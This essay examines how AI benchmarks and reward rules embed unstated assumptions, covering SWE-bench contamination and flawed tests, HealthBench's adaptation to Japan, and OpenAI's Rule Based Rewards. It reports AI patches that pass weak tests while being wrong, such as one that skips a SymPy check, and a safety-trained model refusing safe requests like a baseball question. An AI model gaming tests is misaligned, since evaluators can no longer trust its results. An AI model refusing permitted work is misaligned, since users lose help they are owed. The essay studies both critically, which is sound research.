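OpenAI does not explain in detail how the flaws survived the screening, beyond saying that catching them took several large labelling campaigns. Its procedure suggests that reviewers lacked examples of correct solutions that the tests would reject. Without such an example, a reviewer has to think of one to notice that a test is too narrow, and may not see that requiring the name `get_annotation` is a problem. AI systems had produced few good attempts by 2024, but by 2026 there were 64 runs of o3 on every problem.

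The reviewers were also not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, although OpenAI gave them time to get to know the code. They may have had trouble telling an established project convention from a one-off choice by the author. When selecting tasks, OpenAI included as many as it could of those it expected to take a developer over an hour, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged harder tasks more often.

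As models improved, their failures became more likely to involve flawed problems, even though the tests stayed the same. If a model fails all 82 flawed problems, they make up a quarter of its 334 failures at GPT-4o's score of 33.2%, but 86% of its roughly 95 failures at a score of 80.9%. The screening left a benchmark that was good enough for weak models, because flawed problems accounted for only a minority of their failures.

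### Memory as a way past unstated requirements

A model can meet a requirement that the task never mentions if it has seen the answer. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and so are their fixes, which means that companies may train models on both. Researchers call this contamination. (Looking up the fix during the test is a separate problem.)

OpenAI first noticed it in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the name appears in Django's release notes and an experienced Django programmer might remember it too.

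The company then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern for checking usernames and the lines of code where it belonged. GPT-5 might have given answers away in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell from this exercise how much memorisation adds to a score.

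The tests assume that whoever wrote the patch knows the details of the pull request, so a model passes if it has memorized the pull request and fails if it works out its own solution. OpenAI concluded that improvements in scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and it stopped reporting its scores.

If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%. A commenter in the discussion thread *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, which would mean that it passed at least 51 of the 82. Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain the model's improvement. Aggarwal and Hu point out that, besides recalling a missing detail, a system can guess it or infer it from the surrounding code. For example, it might guess the name `get_annotation` because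 the function gets an annotation. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model recalled, guessed or inferred the missing details.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as a replacement. Its makers had tried to write down the tests' unstated assumptions. Besides a problem description, each task has a list of requirements and an interface that specifies details such as the names of new functions.

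OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a July 2026 audit of these tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each task inside the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

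Its explanation is that people wrote the issues and pull requests for each other, often over long exchanges, and wrote the tests to check one specific change. A contributor who gives a function the wrong name can quickly rename it after reading a reviewer's comment, but an AI system taking the benchmark fails without receiving any comment.

OpenAI was auditing tests used to grade its own models, and it benefits if people blame the tests when those models fail. But it had helped create Verified and had publicly recommended Pro, so both audits were embarrassing. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, because one of them co-wrote the original benchmark and had some reason to defend it. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many repairs concerned only the grading scripts, but in 141 tasks the main defect was a requirement that the tests enforced and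 the instructions omitted.

| Who judged the 731 public tasks | What they counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | Broken for any reason | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken for any reason | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two LLM judges | Tests that reject some reasonable correct fix | 258 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Repaired or removed for any reason | 480 (66%) |
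| Dan and colleagues | Main defect is an unstated requirement | 141 (19%) |

These counts measure different things, and Aggarwal and Hu could not check how often their judges wrongly flag a Pro task. Still, even by the lowest count, about one task in five has an unstated requirement, although the benchmark's makers had set out to state the requirements.

### Writing the missing requirements down

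Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers work through the flagged tasks, which took 404 hours. The engineers followed the principle that the instructions must state any behaviour that the original fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the fix achieves it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The revision counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

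Most of the 119 repairs of this kind are short. In one task, the instructions told the solver to fall back on a directory's name, so two AI systems reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the original fix removes the ".app" ending. The engineers added this requirement to the instructions. It is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which is easy to state once somebody sees the need.

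Dan and colleagues discarded another 22 tasks with unstated requirements because the tests checked how the original fix happened to be written, and stating those requirements would have given away the solution. Some of the original instructions already gave away too much, leading the solver through the fix file by file. Writing down every condition that the tests need may turn a benchmark into a test of whether the system can follow instructions.

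Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so hardly any of the remaining tests are impossible to pass. OpenAI hopes instead for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for AI systems. These would avoid the problem of grading AI with tests written for pull requests, but people who write tasks for a benchmark also leave out requirements. *TestJack* (2026) classed 29 of the 113 prompts in DeepSWE, a benchmark with purpose-written tasks, as underspecified. Those prompts omitted requirements that most of the otherwise successful models then failed to meet.

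### Patches that pass but are wrong

Maintainers' tests can also check too little. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on passing patches from three AI tools. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed at least one test.

A SymPy user found that, with automatic evaluation switched off, the library failed to create an ordinary point and gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The maintainers corrected the check that caused the error. One AI tool's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error and the patch passed the tests, but the library would now accept a point that really did have imaginary coordinates.

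Wang and colleagues also generated new tests to compare each patch with the maintainers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the fix in some situation. They examined 77 of these by hand and found 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue did not specify the detail on which the two solutions differed. From these results, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The 51 undecided cases suggest that narrow tests and weak tests have a common cause, which is that the issue does not record what the maintainers wanted. Without that information, even a researcher who has the maintainers' fix cannot always tell whether a patch that differs from it is wrong.

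In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers named low-coverage tests, which check only part of what the task asks for, as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1%. Dan and colleagues describe a task to add a cache, which stores data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it twice. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

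The errors in the two directions do not cancel out, because even if the totals matched, the benchmark would still fail some sound patches and pass some bad ones. Aggarwal and Hu put the upper bound on the credit lost to strict tests at 7 to 12 points, and Wang and colleagues estimate that weak tests add six, but the two studies covered different AI systems.

### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

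In an ordinary project, a test that checks too little does limited harm because a maintainer also reads the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) added this kind of review to SWE-bench's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

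The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem.

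METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But the maintainers never relied on the tests alone to decide what to merge, so a benchmark that grades patches by the tests alone uses them for a different judgement.

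One of METR's results seems to contradict the audits. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers, who asked only whether a patch worked. A patch that solves the problem but uses the wrong function name might fail the test unfairly and then fail the review for untidy code. The review would appear to confirm the test result, even though the test had rejected the patch for a bad reason.

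## HealthBench: physicians' grading criteria in another health system

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades AI systems' answers to health questions by criteria that physicians wrote separately for each conversation. Whereas SWE-bench's tests failed on different solutions to the same problem, researchers in Japan applied HealthBench's criteria to the same medical problems in a country with different emergency numbers, medicines and insurance.

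HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them with patients or other members of the public. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote 48,562 unique criteria, which an LLM judge applies one at a time. The benchmark as a whole is international, but an individual criterion may apply to only one country. For example, a physician who imagines a patient in Brazil will name Brazil's ambulance number.

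### How one answer gets its score

Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a mistake or a danger. For each conversation, the judge decides which criteria the answer meets. The answer's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total, and a model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

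Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. The four criteria below are invented, and real conversations usually have more.

| Criterion | Points | Answer that gives 192 | Answer that gives 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance on 192 | +9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tells the user not to drive | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | 0 | 0 |
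| Score | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The ambulance number is 192 in Brazil but 119 in Japan, so the answer that could save a Japanese patient gets the lower score. The criterion doesn't say that it applies only in Brazil. That restriction didn't need to be stated while the user was writing in Portuguese, but once the conversation is translated into Japanese, the only sign of the user's country points to Japan.

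### Japanese answers, English criteria

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, used GPT-4.1 to translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese. They gave the translations to two models, GPT-4.1 and the open-source Japanese model LLM-jp-3.1. GPT-4.1 then graded the Japanese answers against the original English criteria.

| GPT-4.1's score | English | Japanese |
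|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.479 | 0.446 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 |
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 |
| Instruction following | 0.631 | 0.395 |

The overall fall of 0.033 is modest. It is also hard to interpret, because the researchers took the English scores from HealthBench's paper instead of rerunning the English test, and graded each Japanese answer only once. Averaging over 5,000 conversations removes much of the randomness, so the fall is probably real. But it could come from clumsy translation, GPT-4.1 being weaker in Japanese, a judge working in two languages, or criteria that do not suit Japan.

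LLM-jp-3.1 scored −0.062, meaning it lost more points than it earned. Most of the low score seems to reflect a real weakness in the model. When a user with sickle cell anaemia asked which painkiller to buy, its answer named two common ones but gave no doses and did not list danger signs such as chest pain and fever. A Japanese physician would presumably want these details too.

### Which criteria did not fit

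To find the mismatches, Hisada and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the material into three groups by how well it suited Japan. Some of what it picked out is plainly local:

- For a user with suicidal thoughts, a criterion might require the number of an American or Russian hotline.
- Some conversations were about billing under Medicare, the American public insurance programme.
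- One criterion assumed that a patient with psoriasis could use clobetasol, a strong steroid, for a short time without supervision. Gemini called this inappropriate in Japan, where the drug needs a prescription.
- One conversation concerned an infection in a patient with cystic fibrosis, which is so rare in Japan that most physicians there would be unfamiliar with it.

The researchers also thought the judge applied the English criteria too literally and marked down answers that were good by Japanese standards. In their example, a user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asks what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommends lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The judge failed this answer on a criterion about protein, noting that it did not mention tempeh, cottage cheese or Greek yogurt.

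This example is weaker than it looks, because the criterion also required advice to eat more protein in order to feel full, and the judge noted that this was missing too. Under HealthBench's instructions to the judge, a criterion is unmet if any part is missing, although an answer need not include every item in a list after "such as" or "including" (the instructions are reprinted in *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). The answer should therefore have failed for omitting the advice about feeling full, whatever foods it named.

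### What the 39.1% counts

The study's main finding comes from Gemini's labels.

| Gemini's label | Conversations | "Rubric criteria" |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable to Japan | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Inapplicable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

Hisada and colleagues conclude that the topics of medical conversations are often universal, but that over 60% of the criteria need changes or cannot be used in Japan. However, the criteria column in their table adds up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, although HealthBench has nearly ten times as many criteria. This is because they prompted Gemini to give one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria and list any problematic ones separately. A single criterion that refers to a foreign hotline could therefore move a whole set out of the table's top row.

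The 60.9% of sets outside that row could contain very different numbers of local criteria. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) give an average of 11.45 criteria per conversation in *When Rubrics Fail*. If every set that Gemini marked had just one local criterion, only about 5% of all criteria would be local. If all the criteria in those sets were local, the share would be about 61%. The labels cannot tell us where in this range the truth lies. (The conversations column is 45 short of 5,000, which the study does not explain.)

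No Japanese physician checked the labels either, as the researchers acknowledge. Their later work suggests that this matters. When a newer model, GPT-5.5, rated how much each set of criteria needed to change, it agreed with the first physician to review the set in only 33 of 79 cases. But two physicians agreed with each other in only 43 of 80 cases, so experts also differ on how much a set needs to change.

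### Japanese physicians revise the criteria

Hisada and colleagues later adapted 79 of the conversations and their 1,022 criteria to Japan. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes, a physician accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. About a third of the criteria (335) had changes specific to Japanese health care in the end. The share would probably be lower across HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many conversations that seemed to need adapting.

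A Brazilian conversation about chest pain gave much the same result as the invented example. One of its criteria, worth nine points, required the answer to give Brazil's emergency numbers. The researchers put the conversation to 18 models three times each, in Japanese. None of the 54 answers met the criterion when it was only translated, but 48 met it after the physicians had adapted it. The other six told the user to get an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number. The same answer by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 before the adaptation and 0.84 after it.

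To measure the effect more widely, they took the 44 conversations that had not themselves needed changes and graded the same answers twice, once with the translated criteria and once with the adapted ones. The judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, and on 25.5% of those with changes specific to Japan. Part of this difference is noise, since the judge also changed its verdict on 7.3% of the criteria whose wording had stayed the same.

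The ranking hardly changed, with all but 14 of the 153 pairs of models keeping their order, and the average score rose by only 0.027. The three highest-scoring models gained over 0.07 each, while some small ones gained nothing. Like the flawed tasks in SWE-bench, the foreign criteria seem to have lowered the scores of the strongest systems most, probably because those systems knew enough about Japanese care to give answers that the old criteria rejected. The translation could be enough for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a model sends Japanese patients to the right place.

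The follow-up also makes it less likely that local medical practice caused the largest falls in the first study. Those falls were in instruction following and communication quality, where only 11 of 116 criteria needed changes specific to Japan, compared with 282 of 743 for accuracy and completeness. Language, or how the judge handled it, better explains the fall in GPT-4.1's instruction following.

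Replacing foreign names with Japanese ones was not always enough to adapt the criteria to Japan. In a case about cough syrup, a criterion with the Japanese brand name substituted would have penalised a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The reviewers also found five criteria that seemed adapted to Japan but still relied on foreign assumptions, such as one that named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist in Japan.

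About a third of the 67 items that reviewers flagged stemmed from mistakes in HealthBench itself, which would cause trouble in any country. In a conversation about postnatal depression, for example, an answer that suggested splitting or skipping a dose of the antidepressant could gain seven points under one criterion and lose ten under another, because HealthBench had merged several physicians' lists of criteria.

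### Tying criteria to guidelines

The Japanese group kept physicians' judgement as the standard but changed which physicians supplied it. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object to the standard itself in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of the strongest clinical evidence, which they argue risks codifying regional biases and individual clinicians' quirks. They expect the worst effects in low- and middle-income countries, partly because the benchmark has little about neglected tropical diseases. Developers can also use such criteria as rewards in training, so a model could learn these biases and quirks.

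They propose linking each criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria backed by more certain medical evidence, as rated by the GRADE system. A "contextual override" would let local circumstances take precedence. *GAPS* (2025) similarly objects that nobody can tell why one HealthBench criterion carries more points than another, and presents a benchmark that generates its criteria automatically from guidelines.

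*Position* (2026) compared physicians' criteria with clinical guidelines in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark based on clinicians' own chats with AI. Of its 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline, 67 concerned something the guideline did not mention, and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline reported a lack of evidence or consensus. A language model did the matching and people checked its work. After allowing for errors, the paper claims that 86% of the criteria had support, so the physicians who wrote them were evidently not just recording personal preferences.

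Regional habits are a different problem, because guidelines also vary by region. The Japanese physicians who adapted HealthBench had to replace the American Heart Association's blood-pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. Even a single publisher can give different advice in different places. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) bases one of its tests on differences between 82 pairs of American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. A criterion that fully agrees with an American guideline may still be wrong in Nairobi, and clinical trials can't establish local facts such as which number to call for an ambulance.

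The proposal would still help, because a dated reference to a national guideline records the country and time in which the criterion was right. When Japan revised its hypertension guideline in 2025, the maintainers of a benchmark with such references could have found every criterion that cited the old edition. A reference can also lead readers to the reason behind the criterion, which MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out. The contextual override is harder to build because it raises the qualification problem again, since somebody has to work out in advance which circumstances should trigger it.

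### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a criterion written for the right country and based on the latest guideline checks only what its author thought of. Farrow and colleagues tested how many errors go undetected as a result. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. A second model, working without reference to the criteria, then inserted a single error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, invented studies and missed contraindications. The researchers graded both versions with each benchmark's own criteria and judge.

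On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The summary score is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher plus half the share of ties, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, meaning the original beat the damaged version only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, scored close to 0.5.

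Many of the errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two to a pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They largely agreed about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the criteria were worst at catching. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose gets practically the same score as the safe version.

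Criteria worked best when they named the fact that the error had changed. On HealthBench, criteria written for a particular question reached 0.61, while general criteria shared by several questions reached 0.54. A physician who writes "recommends paracetamol" probably sees no need to add "at a safe dose", tacitly assuming that whoever answers will, like a colleague, know the dose if they know the drug. But a language model can get the drug right and the dose badly wrong, and a judge that checks only the drug will still award the points.

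Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each known kind of error. It caught 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the judge's training data ended. The second checked an answer's claims by searching for evidence. Among 380 pairs that had tied, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of these claims may have been real errors and others false alarms.

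The ties show that a high score is poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. They cannot be used to estimate how often high-scoring answers contain such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors.

### Criteria written in China for China

Writing criteria locally avoids the problem of translation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,500 cases that 141 physicians in China built from their own practice. Each case has 30 criteria covering the medicine, safety, communication and compliance with local regulations. A physician other than its author reviewed each case.

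The builders also had physicians from China's top-ranked hospitals answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The people who wrote the criteria and those who answered shared a country, a language and a health system, so foreign assumptions can hardly explain the low score. The cases were difficult, since the builders had dropped those on which AI models scored above 50%. A list of 30 criteria also favours answers that spell everything out, and busy physicians leave a good deal unsaid. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria across the whole benchmark, with a language model as the judge, but it would be rash to conclude that it gives better medical advice than the physicians.

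Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average to set a threshold. An answer earns nothing until it meets ten criteria, then earns one point for the tenth and each further one, up to 21. This lowers GPT-5.2's score to 32.9%. They describe the threshold as a reference point, not a standard of clinical safety, and caution that anyone using the benchmark in another health system must revalidate it. Some revalidation may be needed within China too, since a village clinic cannot offer every test and treatment available in a leading city hospital.

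## Rule Based Rewards: a safety policy broken into yes-or-no statements

OpenAI also had a problem with a local phone number when training its own chatbots. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators ranked possible replies to messages about self-harm. Some preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere.

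Developers use such rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and then train a chatbot to write replies that the model scores highly. If annotators assume that every user is American, the chatbot can learn to behave as if that were true, even though nobody wrote the assumption down. Correcting this often means relabelling replies or collecting new rankings.

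Mu and colleagues at OpenAI instead wrote down what a good reply should contain, in statements short enough for a language model to check. Their results are from 2024, and their largest models were about the size of GPT-4. OpenAI had used the method since launching GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

### From a policy to propositions

The method needs two documents. The content policy sorts users' requests, and in the experiments it covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Within each area, it separates requests that the chatbot should refuse from acceptable ones that merely look similar, such as a request for a story in which a character dies by suicide. The behaviour policy then gives each category one of three response types:

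- Hard refusal: a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot help.
- Soft refusal: a sympathetic reply to someone at risk of self-harm, which declines to describe methods.
- Comply: a helpful answer.

Mu and colleagues broke these policies into 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had noticed that language models answered one narrow question more accurately than they rated a reply against a whole policy. Ranking rules specify which combinations of answers are better. In a hard refusal, for example, the apology is required, judgmental language is unacceptable, and a reply with disallowed content ranks lowest.

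An LLM judge, called the grader, considers each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. The training program multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them to the ordinary reward. For a conversation q and a reply r,

R_total(q, r) = R_ordinary(q, r) + w₁φ₁(q, r) + … + w_Nφ_N(q, r).

R_ordinary comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness rankings. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is its weight.

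### Scoring two replies

Suppose a user writes that they want to end their life. Two replies express sympathy and encourage the user to see a doctor, but only the first also gives the US hotline number, 988. The replies, weights and probabilities here are invented.

| | Weight | Reply with 988 | Reply without a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | +2 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 |
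| Encourages professional help | +2 | 0.90 × 2 = 1.80 | 0.90 × 2 = 1.80 |
| Provides resources | −1 | 0.98 × −1 = −0.98 | 0.05 × −1 = −0.05 |
| Judgmental | −3 | 0.02 × −3 = −0.06 | 0.02 × −3 = −0.06 |
| Total | | 4.66 | 5.09 |

The ordinary reward favours the reply with the number, but the rules reverse the order. (The real system uses 23 features for a soft refusal, including the probabilities that the reply belongs to classes such as "ideal".)

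To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write several replies to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable, so that the policy determined their order in advance. For each pair, the fitting program tries to reduce

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply)),

which reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. In the example it leads by 0.43, so the loss is 0.57. For this pair alone, changing the weight on resources from −1 to about −1.6 would remove the loss. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so changing a rule is much cheaper than asking annotators to rank everything again.

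### How well the rules worked

The main comparison used three versions of the same large model: one trained only to be helpful, one also trained on annotators' safety ratings, and one trained using the rules.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
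| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either percentage is low. A chatbot that refused everything would have 100% and 0%, and its F1 would be 0.

The model trained on human feedback lost points because it refused safe requests, including a question about stealing a base in baseball. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked annotators for diverse replies to each request, but had not said how often the replies to a safe request should include a bad refusal. Only a third of the data for safe requests contained one, so the reward model did not learn that such refusals were bad. The researchers corrected the data by hand before the comparison, but better instructions from the start might have narrowed the gap further.

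Rules could also correct this kind of bias after a reward model had learned it. When Mu and colleagues added rules to the reward model trained on the annotators' ratings, a medium-sized chatbot answered 92% of safe requests instead of 75%.

The lead over the helpful-only model is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The rule-trained model avoided disallowed content 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the helpful-only model. The model trained on human feedback did so 99.8% of the time, making it the safest of the three. It has the lowest F1 because the score gives equal weight to a percentage point of needless refusals and a percentage point of unsafe replies. A developer who worried more about unsafe replies than needless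 refusals could reasonably choose differently.

The F1 scores in the table also don't measure the hotline problem, because none of the prompts called for a soft refusal. The evaluators judged 283 to be safe requests and 70 to need a hard refusal. In separate tests, the rule-trained model was at first poor at the style of soft refusals, but it improved when the researchers included more prompts that called for them in training.

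### Who decided what counts as correct

Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on both policies, and treat designing a good policy as outside the paper's scope. The researchers themselves labelled 518 replies for which propositions were true of each. On this set, the grader's mean accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest model, worse than a coin toss, to 93.6% for the largest. They had also adjusted the grader's instructions by hand to fit the set, so 93.6% may somewhat overstate its accuracy on other replies.

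Members of the team, who knew the policies very well, also judged the replies used to calculate the F1 scores, without knowing which model had written each one. This is a good way to test whether a model follows a policy, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the policy, because a model gets full marks for following a mistaken rule.

Outside experts might have set the boundaries differently. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) had four people with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience sort 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". Pairs agreed on about 66% of the messages on average. When one person labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. Agreement about replies was better, with two raters' scores falling within one point of each other on a five-point scale 95% of the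 time.

### What happened to the hotline

The rules removed the annotators' assumption that users are American by discouraging phone numbers altogether. In an ideal soft refusal, the proposition "provides resources" should be false. Mu and colleagues mark down one sample reply specifically because its resources are for the US, but the proposition covers resources for any country. In the invented example, replacing 988 with the right number for the user's country would not change the points from the rules. The grader is given only the conversation, which often doesn't show where the user lives.

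There is good reason to be wary of phone numbers, because a wrong one could delay help for someone in danger. When researchers at Wroclaw Medical University sent chatbots increasingly alarming messages, the chatbots' biggest problem was giving the correct emergency number, according to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

Other evaluators nevertheless treat phone numbers as essential. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental health, the best replies about self-harm give local crisis lines and ask about the user's crisis plan. The constitution in *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, counts it as a failure not to direct such users to professional help, such as hotlines. The therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* criticised chatbots for failing to connect users to crisis resources and for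 not being directive enough. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, report that OpenAI's own ChatGPT now emphasises hotlines and "grounding exercises", which direct a distressed person's attention to their surroundings.

| What the reply does | 2024 rule for a soft refusal | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a hotline or other resource | Should not | *TrustMH-Bench*: the best replies give local crisis lines |
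| Asks for more information | Undesired | *TrustMH-Bench*: the best replies ask about a crisis plan |
| Implies that the user must act urgently | Should not | Therapists: chatbots are not directive enough |
| Suggests a specific solution besides seeking help | Should not | ChatGPT by early 2026: grounding exercises |

Mu and colleagues describe their content policy as a simplified example that does not reflect any real policy, so the table does not show that ChatGPT ever followed these rules exactly. Clinicians also disagree about what a chatbot should do. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, and that some people avoid hotlines because they fear the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will.

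The 2024 rule doesn't include the reason for it, and neither did MYCIN's tetracycline rule. If resources are undesirable because the chatbot doesn't know the user's country, the rule should stop applying once it does. If they are undesirable because a language model might invent a number, the rule should stop applying only when the numbers come from a reliable list. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a chatbot's reply that gets around not knowing the country by giving numbers for the US, Canada and the UK, along with a directory of hotlines in other countries. That reply would also lose marks under the 2024 rule. But anyone who disagrees with the rule can at least find it and change it, whereas the annotators' preference for the US number was hidden in their rankings.

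### Does every refusal need an apology?

Even the rule that a hard refusal must contain a short apology assumes something about language and manners. Mu and colleagues give their examples in English, report no results by language, and do not test whether users elsewhere, or users of a different kind of service, would want the apology.

Some indirect evidence suggests that rules about manners transfer better than rules about facts. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, criteria about communication and following instructions needed local changes far less often than those about accuracy and completeness. But those criteria were for medical answers, and a refusal needs more delicate wording.

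A grader may also misidentify apologies. The Japanese word *sumimasen* can express regret or thanks, or attract a waiter's attention. A grader that checks for an equivalent of "I'm sorry" might count *sumimasen* as an apology when it is only a polite opening, or reject a courteous refusal that contains no such phrase. Saltz and Leibowicz, whose work focuses on English and the US, warn against assuming that recommendations will suit every part of the world equally well.

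### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer who wanted different manners in Japan could now write a separate policy and give it to a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that take a policy and a piece of content and decide how the policy applies. Traditional safety classifiers were trained on thousands of examples that people had labelled under a policy, but not on the policy itself, so changing the policy meant retraining the classifier. OpenAI also teaches its main reasoning models the safety policies directly, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

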